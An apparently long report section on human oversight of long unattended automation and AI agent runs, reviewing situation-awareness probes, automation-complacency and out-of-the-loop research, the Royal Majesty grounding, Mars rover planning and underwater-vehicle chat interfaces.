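Researchers also need to check the record against an independent source. If they draw every probe from the record, the probes can't reveal what it gets wrong or leaves out. In the twenty-hour run that rebuilt delta, only someone with the hidden test results could have written a probe about the failing tests.

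An agent's report can leave out much of the information in the full record. *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (2026) asked language models questions about coding runs. The recovery score was 0.93 when the models had the full record and 0.52 when they had only the agents' reports.

### Measuring drift over a long run

SAGAT's timings suit short simulations, so a run that lasts all day needs a different schedule. Questioning the operator is easier during such a run, though, because they are away from the displays anyway and nothing has to be frozen.

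Someone other than the operator reads the execution record and writes the probes, some about facts that have changed since the last briefing and some about facts that haven't. For each probe, they work out what the operator should do under each possible answer. If the decision is the same for every answer, the probe gets zero weight. A probe that could decide whether the run continues gets more weight than one that would only change an instruction.

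Researchers then ask operators the probe questions at several delays after a briefing. Ideally they question different people at each delay, because a probe such as "Is the agent still testing six families?" suggests that it may not be. For the same reason, before operators see any probes, they should write down whether they would continue, redirect or stop the run. They give a probability between 1% and 99% with each answer, which keeps the score finite.

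The weighted gap at time $t$ is

$$G(t) = \frac{\sum_i w_i \log_2 \frac{1}{p_i(t)}}{\sum_i w_i}$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of probe $i$ and $p_i(t)$ is the probability the operator gives to the answer that is true at that time. This is Sheridan's measure of miscalibration, averaged over the probes. Answering 50% to every yes-or-no probe again gives a gap of 1 bit.

In this invented example, an operator reads a briefing on a research agent at 10:00 and then does other work. The agent drops four of its six model families at 13:00 and passes the halfway point of its budget at 16:00. The same person answers all three times to keep the arithmetic short. The percentages are the probabilities the operator gives to the true answer.

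| Probe | Weight | 10:00 | 14:00 | 18:00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the agent still testing all six families? (Yes, then no from 13:00) | 3 | 95% | 5% | 5% |
| Do partially correct answers earn credit? (No) | 3 | 90% | 80% | 70% |
| Has the agent spent over half its budget? (No, then yes from 16:00) | 1 | 90% | 80% | 60% |
| Did all the crashed experiments test one hypothesis? (Yes) | 1 | 80% | 70% | 60% |
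| Did experiment 17 need a second attempt? (Yes) | 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| **Weighted gap, in bits** | | **0.14** | **1.85** | **2.00** |

At 18:00 the operator leans toward the right answer on three of the four probes that count, so a test that only marked answers right or wrong would give a score of 75%. The weighted gap is 2 bits, twice that of somebody who knew nothing about the run. About four-fifths of it comes from the belief that the agent is still testing six families. If the operator had answered 50% to that probe, the gap would have been 0.75 bits. Telling the operator that the briefing might be out of date could therefore help a good deal, even without saying what had changed.

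The example also separates the effect of forgetting from the effect of changed facts. Between 10:00 and 18:00, the gap grew from 0.19 to 0.57 bits on the two weighted probes whose answers stayed the same, because the operator's memory of the briefing faded. It grew from 0.09 to 3.43 bits on the two whose answers changed. Rereading the morning's briefing would refresh the operator's memory but strengthen the false belief about the six families.

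These figures depend heavily on the weights and on the logarithm, which penalizes confident mistakes severely. Squared error, a common alternative, penalizes them less. Researchers should choose the weights and the scoring rule before seeing any answers.

### From awareness to intervention

An operator with a small gap may still fail to act. Bakdash et al. (2021) pooled 678 correlations between situation awareness and performance from 77 papers and found a mean of 0.26, which accounts for about 7% of the variation in performance. The plausible range for an individual correlation ran from −0.15 to 0.60, so in some settings better awareness might go with slightly worse performance. Bakdash et al. warn that improving awareness may not meaningfully improve performance. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, describes the relationship as moderate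 and positive. Both papers concern task performance in general, and an operator's decision to interrupt a long run could depend on awareness more strongly or more weakly than task performance does.

Probes test only whether operators have access to the relevant facts, which is one of several things an intervention requires. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, reports on a mid-2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl that brought together specialists in computing, psychology, philosophy and law. It defines human oversight of AI as monitoring and intervening to reduce risks, and calls it effective only if the risks fall far enough. It names four factors that shape effectiveness: access to the relevant facts, the power to change what happens, self-control and fitting intentions.

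A study should therefore measure separately how many operators know about a problem and how many of those intervene. Suppose that 60% know, that 70% of them intervene, and that 10% of those who don't know intervene anyway, by luck or caution. The overall rate of intervention is $0.6 \times 0.7 + 0.4 \times 0.1$, or 46%. Raising the share who know to 80% would bring it to 58%, and so would instead getting 90% of the informed operators to intervene. The second improvement might require only clear authority to stop a run. The same study should include runs with nothing wrong, because otherwise an operator who stops every run would get a perfect score.

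The Dagstuhl working group on evaluation proposes measuring much more than the operator:

- for the organization, documentation, overall success and costs
- for the people overseeing, their knowledge, motivation, efficiency and mental workload
- for the AI system, its performance with and without oversight
- for the tools that support oversight, how interpretable they are and how well they detect problems
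- for interventions, how well they work, how long a problem takes to resolve and whether the action followed protocol

The group offers these as suggestions, without formulas or thresholds, and Langer and colleagues acknowledge that deciding how much oversight is sufficient requires a normative judgment. The group proposes measuring operators' knowledge of the domain, the AI model and the oversight task. This knowledge belongs mainly to the mental model, so the morning after the agent dropped four model families, an operator could score perfectly without knowing it had done so. The report lists situation awareness among the relevant human factors, but a usable test for long runs would need to add probes about the current task state.

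Comparing performance with and without oversight is the most direct test of whether oversight does any good, but it takes a lot of time when runs are long. To detect a rise in the share of successful runs from 60% to 75%, at the usual 5% significance and 80% power, researchers would need about 150 runs in each condition, or 300 nights of work for a single agent. It would take less time to save one run at a point where somebody ought to intervene and restore it for many operators in turn. Another of the seminar's working groups recommends sandboxes and simulation for testing oversight, which would make such replays possible.

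## Why people who watch automation lose track of it

Cummings and Mitchell's drone operators had every display in front of them and still overlooked drones that needed help. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, had given reasons to expect this 25 years earlier in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She argued that designers who try to remove an unreliable human operator still leave that person the tasks they could not automate. These are usually watching the automation for faults and taking over when one occurs. Both tasks depend on skills and knowledge that people gain by running the process themselves, which the automation now does.

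Bainbridge's examples came mostly from industrial process plants. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly with a few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and sends it swinging around the target. Manual skill fades without use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may be a beginner again. That operator will probably have to take over when something has already gone wrong and the process needs unusual handling. Knowledge fades too, because people recall best what they use often. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation would lack those skills. She suggested a short period of hands-on control in each shift, or simulator practice where that was impossible.

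Designers give decisions to a computer because it makes them faster than a person and weighs more factors, so the person monitoring it cannot check in real time that it is following its rules. The person can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. Bainbridge called this an impossible task and asked on what basis the person could accept or reject the decisions if designers had automated them because human judgment was inadequate.

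Automation can also hide a fault by compensating for it. Suppose a tank springs a slow leak and its controller opens the inlet valve a little further every hour. The level on the display stays constant until the valve is fully open, and then it drops. Bainbridge concluded that automatic systems should fail obviously. She argued from other people's research and her knowledge of control rooms, and much of the experimental work on the subject came later.

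### Vigilance

Drawing on Norman Mackworth's 1950 laboratory work on how long people can keep watch, Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Operators therefore need an alarm to alert them, which raises the question of who will notice when the alarm stops working. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, since people can write down numbers without taking them in.

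Accident investigators often blame lapses in vigilance. Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian (2017), in *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, cite an analysis of reports to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. Among incidents in which the analysts suspected over-reliance on automation, 77% involved a probable vigilance failure. The analysts judged both the over-reliance and the vigilance failures afterwards, so the figure is better evidence of how analysts explain incidents than of how often attention lapses.

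In *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance*, Ficarella, Maille and colleagues (2026) tried to separate declining vigilance from disengagement, meaning that a person puts less mental effort into the task. Twelve volunteers watched a simplified aircraft display for about 90 minutes, with a break halfway. Altitude, speed, heading and flap position fluctuated slightly throughout. Occasionally the autopilot made a real, three-second change to one of them, and the volunteer had to report whether it went in the same direction as the previous change. The waits between changes ranged from 8 to 92 seconds, and short waits were much more common so that a long wait gave no hint that the next change was due.

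As the session went on, the volunteers blinked more often and for longer, which suggests falling vigilance, but their answers did not get slower or less accurate. During long waits, however, they moved their eyes less, fixed them on one spot for longer, and then responded more slowly when the change came. The longest wait added about a quarter of a second to their response time compared with the shortest, if the statistical model's coefficient is in seconds, as it appears to be. Accuracy stayed at about 90%.

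A quarter of a second is short, but the analysis left out every trial in which the volunteer gave no answer. Ficarella and colleagues put these at about 10% of the total, but 12 people with 152 changes each should have produced 1,824 answers and the analysis covers 1,533, which would put the missing share at 16%. Failing to respond is the worst result of disengagement, so the study may understate the effect. There is also little hope of detecting disengaged operators by tracking their eyes. Software trained on the eye movements predicted whether a response would be fast or slow with at most 56% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

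### Reliance on a system that rarely fails

The results of a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh are hard to explain by tired attention alone. Non-pilots used a flight simulation in which they kept the aircraft on track and managed its fuel by hand. Automation monitored the aircraft's systems for faults, and participants had to catch the ones it missed. The automation's reliability stayed constant for some participants and varied for others. After about 20 minutes, participants in the constant group were substantially worse at catching the automation's failures than those in the variable group.

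According to Gouraud and colleagues' review, people who watched for faults by hand while doing two other tasks detected over 70% of them, and the rate fell well below that once automation took over the watching. But Parasuraman and colleagues found that when monitoring the automation was participants' only task, they detected faults very efficiently, and the pattern of the automation's reliability made no difference. People were able to monitor the automation, but they turned their attention to other work when they had it. Operators of long unattended runs nearly always have other work, which is a large part of why they delegate.

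*Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2018) defines complacency as checking a system less than optimally because of too much trust in it. By that definition, identifying complacency requires first working out how often the operator should check. One way to do this is to use the square-root formula for the best interval between checks. If consequential failures become 100 times rarer and the costs stay the same, the best interval becomes ten times as long, so an ideal operator discovers each failure about ten times as late. An investigator who knows about the failure may mistake this delay for negligence, even though the operator checked as often as they should have.

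Real operators probably do worse than the ideal. Gouraud and colleagues' review cites several studies in which people checked the underlying readings less often when automation was interpreting them, though this is a mistake only if they check too rarely. *Humans and Automation*, a widely cited review, says that monitoring depends on workload, the automation's reliability and consistency, and how visible its state is, and designers have some control over that visibility. False alarms have the opposite effect to checking too little, and commonly lead operators to neglect or underuse the automation.

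### Mind wandering

An operator's attention can drift from the automation without moving to other work. Gouraud and colleagues had 16 volunteers from ONERA, the French aerospace laboratory, supervise an autopilot that steered a simulated drone around obstacles. Each person did two sessions of about 50 minutes on separate days. In one session the autopilot chose the wrong side in 27 of 67 encounters, and in the other it did so in five. About every two minutes, participants answered a question on a screen beside the display about where their attention had just been.

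The share of answers reporting thoughts unrelated to the task, such as a memory or the last meal, rose from 30% in the first ten minutes to 47% in the last ten. In those last ten minutes, another 33% of answers reported thoughts about the task but not about the next decision, such as how well the person was doing. Only about one in five answers came from people who were concentrating on the drone or had been distracted by something around them.

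The volunteers' minds wandered about equally in both sessions, though the researchers had expected more wandering when the autopilot was reliable. The volunteers trusted the reliable autopilot more, rating it 3.8 out of 5 against 2.9 for the other, so the result is evidence against the idea that trust causes mind wandering. The evidence is weak because the sixteen volunteers were newcomers who used the autopilot for less than an hour per session. The researchers point out that complacency may take longer to develop, since professionals supervise their systems for thousands of hours.

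Mind-wandering also did surprisingly little harm. People caught an average of 4.6 of the five errors in the reliable session and 23.4 of the 27 in the other. (The paper swaps these two averages, but 23.4 can only belong to the session with 27 errors.) An orange circle around the obstacle warned them of an impending collision, and they had to click twice in every encounter to acknowledge what the autopilot was doing. Without the warning and the clicks, operators would have had much less to bring their attention back.

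What operators think about may matter more than how many thoughts they have. Gouraud and colleagues' review describes a simulator study by Casner and Schooler in which pilots flying an approach were more prone to think about unrelated things when the level of automation was high and they were not interacting with it. In principle, the automation had freed them to plan the rest of the flight, but they tended not to use the time for that planning, which is the source of projection, the third level of situation awareness.

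### Watching instead of doing

A person can pay full attention to a machine's decisions and still understand them less well than decisions they make themselves. In 1995, Endsley and Esin Kiris studied a navigation task in which an expert system, a program that applies rules taken from human specialists, made some or all of the decisions. After the expert system failed, people with low situation awareness took longer to make decisions themselves. How much awareness people lost depended on how much control they had kept. Endsley and Kiris considered vigilance, complacency and poorer feedback as possible causes of the loss, but concluded that the most likely cause was the shift from active to passive processing of information.

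The probable mechanism is the generation effect, a finding from memory research that people remember things they produce themselves better than things they are given. An operator who has to choose which four model families to drop must think about the budget, what each family would add and what the study is meant to show. An operator who only reads that the agent has dropped four families can skip this thinking and still feel informed.

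Some other experiments fit this account. In *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014), a computer located and identified targets. The pilot made the final decision to release the weapon under partial automation, but not under full automation. People responded faster on a monitoring task when automation was partial. Gouraud and colleagues' review also describes air traffic controllers who were poor at detecting conflicts when they passively watched recorded traffic.

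Endsley and Kiris's result suggested a remedy: automate only part of the job and keep the person deciding. Endsley and David Kaber tested a range of such arrangements on a different control task in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999). This time more automation went with better awareness, and the level of automation had almost no relation to how well people recovered when the automation failed. The first experiment therefore does not establish a general rule.

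### Losing track of the mode

Many machines respond to the same command differently depending on their mode. An operator who is wrong about the mode can give a command that would be correct only in the mode they think the machine is in. In 1992, an Airbus A320 crashed on its approach to Strasbourg. A presentation by SA Technologies, Endsley's company, lists a mode error as the possible cause. The crew may have entered a descent of 3,300 feet per minute when they meant an angle of 3.3 degrees. At an approach speed of 145 knots, 3.3 degrees is a descent of about 850 feet per minute, so the aircraft would have descended almost four times as fast as intended. According to Gouraud and colleagues' review, the unit appeared on the selection button and not on the display with the number.

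In this case the crew set the mode themselves, but automation can also change modes or switch itself off without the crew noticing. In 1972, the crew of an Eastern Airlines L-1011 were concentrating on a cockpit warning light and missed that the autopilot had disengaged and the aircraft was slowly descending, until it crashed in clear weather. In 1995, the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* ran aground after its navigation system changed modes unnoticed.

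Nadine Sarter, David Woods and colleagues used the term "automation surprise" for cases where a system behaves differently from what its operator expects. Their cockpit research established mode awareness as a subject of study. Mode awareness requires knowing which mode the system is in and what it will do in that mode. An operator can therefore be surprised after losing track of the current mode or because they misunderstand how the system works, and a clearer mode display fixes only the first problem.

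AI agents also have modes, even if nobody calls them that. After an update lowered Codex's default reasoning level, the same instruction produced less thinking, and an operator who hadn't read the release notes had no obvious way to tell. Power plant operators told one researcher they generally avoided the higher levels of automation because they "don't know what it is doing".

### Pooling the experiments

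In 2014, Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and two colleagues pooled 18 experiments to test whether more automation generally makes people worse at coping with its failures. Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation. The researchers divided the work into four stages: acquiring information, analyzing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. They treated automation as greater if it did more of a given stage or took over a later one.

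Few of the experiments reported effect sizes, so the researchers ranked the conditions within each one and calculated a rank correlation, Kendall's tau. It is 1 if every step up in automation raised the outcome in question, −1 if every step lowered it, and 0 if there was no consistent relationship. A negative figure is therefore bad news for performance and awareness but good news for workload. Conditions that did not differ significantly counted as tied. Averaging over the experiments gave these figures:

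| Outcome | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | 0.51 |
| Performance after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

With more automation, people and automation together performed better while it worked, but people performed worse on their own after it stopped. Human-factors researchers call this the lumberjack effect, after the saying that the higher the tree, the farther it falls. The evidence on awareness was more mixed than the average suggests. Five experiments found that awareness declined with more automation, four found no effect and two found that it improved. Endsley and Kiris's experiment had among the most negative results, with a correlation of −0.84 between the degree of automation and both awareness and recovery.

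The drawbacks were greatest when automation went from analyzing information to choosing actions. Across six experiments that crossed this boundary, the correlation between degree of automation and routine performance rose to 0.68, while the correlation with performance after a breakdown fell to −0.90. Onnasch and colleagues therefore recommended keeping people involved in choosing and carrying out actions wherever recovery from failure is a serious concern. They found no degree of automation below which the benefits came without drawbacks, and doubted simple advice to use a "medium" amount.

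The figure of −0.90 deserves less weight than it has received, because only two of the six experiments have a score for performance after a breakdown (−0.82 and −1), and both came from Onnasch's own research group in Berlin. The boundary makes psychological sense, because it is where people stop making decisions themselves and start receiving them from the automation, but its location rests on those two studies. An AI agent that works overnight is well past that boundary in any case, since it chooses its actions and carries them out for hours at a time.

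### Does the trade-off hold for professionals?

Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who study nuclear control rooms, think designers should not rely on these results. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, they point out that only four of the 18 experiments included anyone other than students. They compare those four with their own experiment, in which licensed nuclear plant operators worked through complex scenarios in a full-scale simulator with four levels of automated procedures. More automation made no significant difference to routine performance or workload, and situation awareness rose with automation, although it was expected to fall.

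Of the other four, one found that routine performance improved with more automation, one found that it got worse, and two found no difference. None of the three that measured awareness found an effect. Jamieson and Skraaning conclude that the trade-off may hold for simple tasks that students can learn in a few hours, but that there is little evidence for it in complex work. They also doubt that anyone can sensibly rank real automation from less to more. Several airlines adopted explicit levels of automation for their cockpits and then dropped them, because pilots combine autopilot, flight director and automatic throttle in ways that don't fit a single scale.

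Their criticism of the samples is fair, but the comparison barely tests performance after a breakdown, which is the most important half of the trade-off. They list no score for it in their own experiment. Only one of the other four studies has such a score, and that study, of air traffic controllers, found no significant effect. On recovery, then, the evidence against the trade-off among professionals is a single null result. A zero in this scoring may mean only that the study was too small to detect an effect.

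Wickens has defended the trade-off model twice. In *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After* (2017), he replied to similar doubts from Kaber, arguing that both simpler and more elaborate versions of the model could answer some of Kaber's concerns about its use in design. In 2020, after Jamieson and Skraaning had published their experiment in full, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues argued that it was not a proper test of the model. They objected to the kind of automation it used and the way it measured awareness, questioned whether it had measured routine performance at all, and thought its statistical power might be too low.

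The nuclear result still suggests that automation may well make a plant easier to follow when it works through a written procedure step by step, in front of a crew that knows the procedure. If so, the damage automation does to awareness depends on how visible and predictable its actions are, as well as on how much it takes over. An agent that invents its own next experiment is much less predictable than one following a known procedure.

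### Are complacency and lost awareness explanations at all?

Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel argued in *Human Factors and Folk Models* (2004) that terms such as complacency and loss of situation awareness relabel what happened without explaining it. For example, an investigator might say that a crew flew into a hill because they had lost situation awareness, when the only evidence that they had lost it is that they flew into the hill. The explanation is circular, and no accident could count against it. Dekker and Hollnagel wanted researchers to break such broad terms into smaller parts that they could measure.

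Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Wickens replied in 2008 that the concepts are supported by a large body of experimental evidence and lead to predictions that can be proved wrong. Researchers can measure situation awareness separately from performance, and someone who understands a situation well may still handle it badly. The concepts also suggest different remedies. An overloaded operator needs less to do, while one who has lost awareness may need a better display.

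The reply succeeds for studies that measure the operator's state separately from the error. If researchers freeze a simulation and find that a pilot doesn't know the altitude, they have learned something about the pilot before anything has gone wrong. The charge is harder to dismiss when researchers infer the state from the error. Onnasch and colleagues counted some mistakes, such as overlooking a problem that the automation had failed to flag, as signs of lost awareness. To the extent that their awareness figure consists of such mistakes, it can't explain why people make them. The 1993 experiment has the same problem with complacency, because it measured missed failures. Comparing records of where people looked with where they should have looked would provide independent evidence.

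A useful explanation of why an operator lost track of a long unattended run identifies which fact the operator had wrong, when it changed, what they could have seen, and why they did not see it. Saying that the operator "was out of the loop" or that the crew lost awareness explains little.

### From minutes to days

The two sessions with known lengths lasted about 50 and 90 minutes, and the volunteers sat in front of the display throughout. The longest wait between events in the eye-movement study was 92 seconds. An operator who leaves an agent alone for six hours is away about 235 times as long. The study has no data on longer waits, so it can't support a straight-line extrapolation of its slowing, which would add about a minute to the operator's response after six hours.

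Declining vigilance and mind wandering affect people who are watching, such as control room staff overseeing a ship or a fleet of drones. They do not apply to a researcher who is asleep while the system runs. Passive processing is probably more relevant to absent operators. If people understand a decision less well when they watch a machine make it, they are unlikely to understand it better when they read about it the next morning. Unclear modes are also a problem for absent operators, who have even fewer chances to notice that a mode has changed.

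Short experiments probably underestimate how much operators rely on automation, because trust that takes months of good results to build cannot develop in an hour. They also cannot show skills fading. Bainbridge warned about operators who no longer know how to run the plant after years without practice, but a volunteer who learned the task that morning has no old skill to lose. Experiments may also overstate lapses, because volunteers have little at stake and professionals may guard against lapses that students let happen.

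The largest difference is in how the automation fails. Onnasch and colleagues measured recovery using experiments in which the automation broke down completely and people had to take over the task. The overnight agent that adopts a bad scoring threshold keeps running experiments and writing reports, so its operator has to notice that something is wrong before they can step in.

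## Long missions at sea, underwater and on Mars

In June 1995, the autopilot on the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* steered for 33 hours by a position that no longer came from satellites, and none of the ship's officers noticed. The ship ran onto a shoal about 10 nautical miles east of Nantucket Island, Massachusetts, with 1,509 people on board. The officers thought they were 17 miles from there, in the shipping lanes to Boston. Nobody was hurt, but damage and lost revenue came to about \$7 million. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the voyage from logs and testimony in *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997).

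### How the *Royal Majesty* went off course

The ship left St. George's, Bermuda, at noon on June 9 for a voyage that normally took 41 hours. Its autopilot followed a programmed track using positions from a GPS receiver. At about 12:30 the navigator compared the GPS position with one from Loran-C, an older system that used radio signals from stations on land. The two agreed to within about a mile.

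Soon afterwards the cable to the GPS antenna came loose. An automatic log shows the satellite data dropping out at 12:52, returning briefly at 13:09 and stopping for good at 13:11. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a ship's position from its last known position, its speed and its compass heading. The estimate did not account for the wind and sea, which were pushing the ship west-southwest. The ship was 17 miles off course after 33 hours, so it must have drifted at an average of about half a knot (half a nautical mile per hour).

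The receiver marked its data as invalid, but the autopilot did not read the mark. Raytheon, which made the receiver, assumed that other equipment would check it. STN Atlas, which made the autopilot, assumed that a GPS receiver without a satellite signal would send blank positions, stop sending or repeat the same position.

The autopilot also compared the GPS position with its own estimate, and would have sounded a loud alarm if they had differed by more than 200 meters. But the GPS and the autopilot were now both dead reckoning from the same compass and speed log, so their positions agreed. If the autopilot had compared its estimate with the ship's true position, the alarm would have sounded after about 13 minutes of drifting at half a knot.

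The only warnings came from the receiver, which chirped for one second and showed two small codes, "SOL" and "DR", for as long as it had no satellite signal. The receiver was in the chart room behind the officers' console, and whoever installed it had not connected its external alarm. The officers knew the codes from earlier signal losses, which usually set off the autopilot's alarm and cleared within minutes. During this signal loss there was no alarm, and they all testified that they did not see the codes before the grounding.

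The table sets what was true beside what the officers believed. The 14-mile figure assumes a steady drift.

| Time | What was true | What the officers believed |
|---|---|---|
| June 9, 12:30 | GPS was working and agreed with Loran-C | The same |
| June 9, 13:11 | The receiver had begun to estimate the position | Satellites were still supplying it |
| June 10, 17:00 | The ship was about 14 miles off its track | It was on its track |
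| June 10, 19:20 | It passed a buoy that probably marked a wreck | It passed the BA buoy, at the entrance to the Boston lanes |
| June 10, 20:00 | Nobody had identified that buoy by eye | The second officer took over a ship that had entered the lanes |
| June 10, about 20:30 | Lookouts could see red lights on Nantucket | The ship was in the lanes, where those lights are not normally visible |
| June 10, 21:45 | Nobody had seen BB, the next buoy in the lanes | The master thought the second officer had seen it; the second officer thought the radar had missed it |
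| June 10, 22:25 | The ship was aground | The master checked GPS against Loran-C and found the error |

### Why every watch inherited the error

Three officers took turns at four-hour watches, and the error went unnoticed through eight changes of watch. The officers plotted the ship's position on a paper chart every hour, as the master required, but they took the coordinates from the GPS receiver. The chart, the radar map and the GPS display therefore all showed the same wrong position. The latest plot was never much more than an hour old, but since the first afternoon the officers had been wrong to believe that its coordinates came from satellites. Plotting every ten minutes would not have helped, because the coordinates would still have come from the same receiver.

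The master did seek independent evidence, asking the chief officer three times whether he had seen the BA buoy. At 18:45 the chief officer found a radar target about where the GPS led him to expect the buoy, and took it for BA. Glare from the setting sun kept him from confirming this by eye. He told the master that the ship had passed the buoy and that he had detected it on radar, and the master did not then ask whether he had also seen it by eye. The chief officer did not mention the doubt at the 20:00 handover either, so his colleagues were told his conclusion but not how weak the evidence for it was.

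Checking Loran-C would have exposed the error. It showed the right position at the site of the grounding, and the NTSB found no sign that it had malfunctioned earlier. The chief officer testified that he compared the two systems at 17:00 and 18:00 and found them about a mile apart, but by then the difference should have been about 14 miles. The NTSB concluded that the officers were not deliberately cross-checking. A comparison at the first change of watch might have been inconclusive, because the ship had drifted only about 1.4 miles and the two systems could differ by a mile near Bermuda, but by midnight the error was probably more than five miles.

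The hourly plots would have looked the same whether or not the ship was on course, so they were no reason to discount the evidence that appeared on the last evening. Suppose the second officer began his watch believing that the odds against being far off course were 1,000 to 1. If failing to see the BB buoy is 20 times as likely when a ship is off course, that shortens the odds to 50 to 1. If seeing the red lights is 50 times as likely, that brings the odds to even. These numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes the clues are independent, but it shows how an officer could reasonably dismiss either clue alone and still be wrong to dismiss both. The second officer only had to walk to the chart room to check the Loran-C. Instead, he told the master that he had seen BB, later explaining that he had "checked the GPS and was on track".

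The officers' equipment settings made two other checks unavailable. The second officer had reduced the radar's range from 12 miles to 6, which kept Nantucket off the screen. The depth alarm, which officers normally set to go off with three meters of water under the keel, was still at its harbor setting of zero. Set to three meters, it might have warned them up to 40 minutes before the grounding.

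The NTSB blamed the officers' overreliance on automation, their training, the bridge's design and the second officer's failure to act on the clues. It suggested that three and a half years of reliable GPS may have made the officers complacent, convincing them that they did not need a second source. But monitoring the main console more carefully would not have revealed the problem, because the console looked the same whether the position came from satellites or from dead reckoning. The NTSB recommended that bridge systems compare independent position receivers, and that critical alarms sound until someone silences them.

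### A day's work on Mars

The *Royal Majesty*'s officers were on board and could have checked their position at any time, but the team that operates NASA's Perseverance rover cannot check on it whenever they want. A radio signal takes about 3 to 22 minutes to travel between Earth and Mars, depending on the planets' positions, and the rover sends most of its data through orbiters that pass overhead only at certain times.

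The team therefore works in cycles. It assesses the rover's state and surroundings from the latest data, plans a set of activities and sends the plan. The rover carries out the plan and returns data for the next assessment. *Onboard Planner Flight Software* (Gaines, 2025) gives an example of a rover's day on Mars. The rover receives its plan, does some science, drives, photographs its new surroundings and transmits data through an orbiter. It then sleeps, waking between naps to make more observations.

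Each plan also gives the team a prediction to check. If the team expects a drive to end beside a certain rock with the battery 70% charged, the next data will show whether it did. Photographs can show that the wheels slipped and the rover stopped short, even if its count of wheel turns puts it beside the rock. The *Royal Majesty*'s hourly plots lacked this kind of independent evidence. Although the team may know little about the rover's present state after a night without contact, it knows what should have happened and which differences to look for.

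A fixed timetable makes this comparison simple but wastes time. Activities vary in length, so planners allowed generous durations. They wanted fewer than one plan in 100 to lose an activity because the previous one overran. When an activity finished early, the rover could not use the leftover time.

Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) began developing a more flexible system, Simple Planner, in 2016. According to JPL (2025), it entered operation on October 5, 2023. It lets the rover adjust its schedule when temperatures or battery performance are unexpected, or when activities fail, finish early or run late.

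The rover gets more done, but the team can no longer predict its exact timeline. If three activities can each finish early or on time, there are eight possible combinations, before counting changes in temperature or battery charge. A departure from the expected schedule may be a fault or normal rescheduling by the planner.

### Explaining why a rover skipped something

The Perseverance team had already faced a version of this problem with Copilot, the ground-based scheduler it uses to arrange when the rover wakes, sleeps and warms up its equipment. Developers built Crosscheck to show users how Copilot put a schedule together and why it left activities out.

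It is harder to understand why a scheduler left out an activity than why it put one at the wrong time. If it schedules a photograph for the middle of the night, a scientist can see that somebody forgot to require daylight. But a missing photograph could be due to energy, temperature, timing or a conflict with another activity, and the finished schedule doesn't show which.

The rover's onboard planner schedules activities in order of priority and doesn't revise earlier choices. Suppose the battery can spare 100 units of energy. A drive needs 60, a panorama 30 and a weather measurement 20, in that order of priority. The drive and the panorama use 90 units, so the measurement doesn't fit. A scientist who sees only that the measurement was left out might try moving it to another hour, which wouldn't help. Someone who can see each step would know to trim the panorama by 10 units so that all three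 fit.

Now suppose the rover's battery turns out to have only 85 units to spare. The drive leaves 25, which is too little for the panorama but enough for the measurement. The rover takes the measurement and skips the panorama, the opposite of what the team predicted. This looks like a mistake in the priorities unless the team has the battery figure, which lets them repeat the calculation and get the same result.

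To explain an onboard decision, the team needs the rules the planner followed and the inputs it had at the time. *Simple Planner* (Connell, 2025) describes the system as having both flight and ground components, which suits this need. Even a complete explanation can mislead if an input is wrong. If the panorama uses 40 units and someone has entered 30, the explanation will describe the calculation correctly but give the team a false idea of how much charge the battery will have left.

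### Underwater vehicles and the MIRIAM experiments

Radio barely works underwater, so autonomous underwater vehicles communicate by sound, which carries far less data. Robb, Chiyah Garcia and colleagues (2018), in *Keep Me in the Loop*, note that a vehicle often cannot send its operator everything they need to make an informed decision. One remedy, described in *A Natural Language Interface with Relayed Acoustic Communications* (2018), is a surface vehicle that communicates with the underwater vehicles by sound and relays messages by radio. This extends the range of contact, but the underwater link is still slow.

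The vehicles may also depart from the plan their operators approved. Neptune, the software in these studies, calculates a provisional track for each vehicle from the mission's objectives. If currents change or a sensor detects something new, a vehicle may switch to a different objective, so an operator who remembers the provisional track perfectly can still be wrong about where the vehicle is going.

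Helen Hastie, David Robb and colleagues at Heriot-Watt University worked with Neptune's maker, SeeByte, to build MIRIAM, a chat program that helps operators follow missions. It runs beside SeeTrack, SeeByte's map and status display, and uses fixed rules and templates rather than a language model. Operators can type questions, such as how much of a survey is complete, and MIRIAM also sends alerts about faults, low batteries and finished objectives.

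Robb and colleagues tested MIRIAM with 16 people who had helped develop the original system. The participants watched a recorded simulation of a single-vehicle mission, sped up eight times, with both MIRIAM and the map available. The researchers paused the recording at set times and asked eight questions in all, covering the three levels of situation awareness. One question was whether the battery had enough charge to reach the recovery point. Participants also said whether each answer came from the chat, the map or both.

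On average, participants answered 85% of the questions correctly. They used the chat for an average of 6.3 of the eight answers and the map for 3.9, with answers that drew on both counted under each. People who more strongly preferred to think in diagrams used the chat less and scored lower. After adjusting for this preference, the researchers found that answering correctly had a correlation of 0.72 with using the chat and −0.58 with using the map.

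Nobody in the study used graphics alone, although Robb and colleagues present the result as evidence that adding chat to graphics improves awareness. People who were better at finding answers may have preferred the chat, or the questions may have suited it. With 16 participants and a measured correlation of 0.72, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.9. The study also may not have tested memory. The researchers paused the mission but don't mention hiding the screens, and they describe participants as extracting information from the interface. If the screens stayed visible, the 85% mostly measures how well people could look things up.

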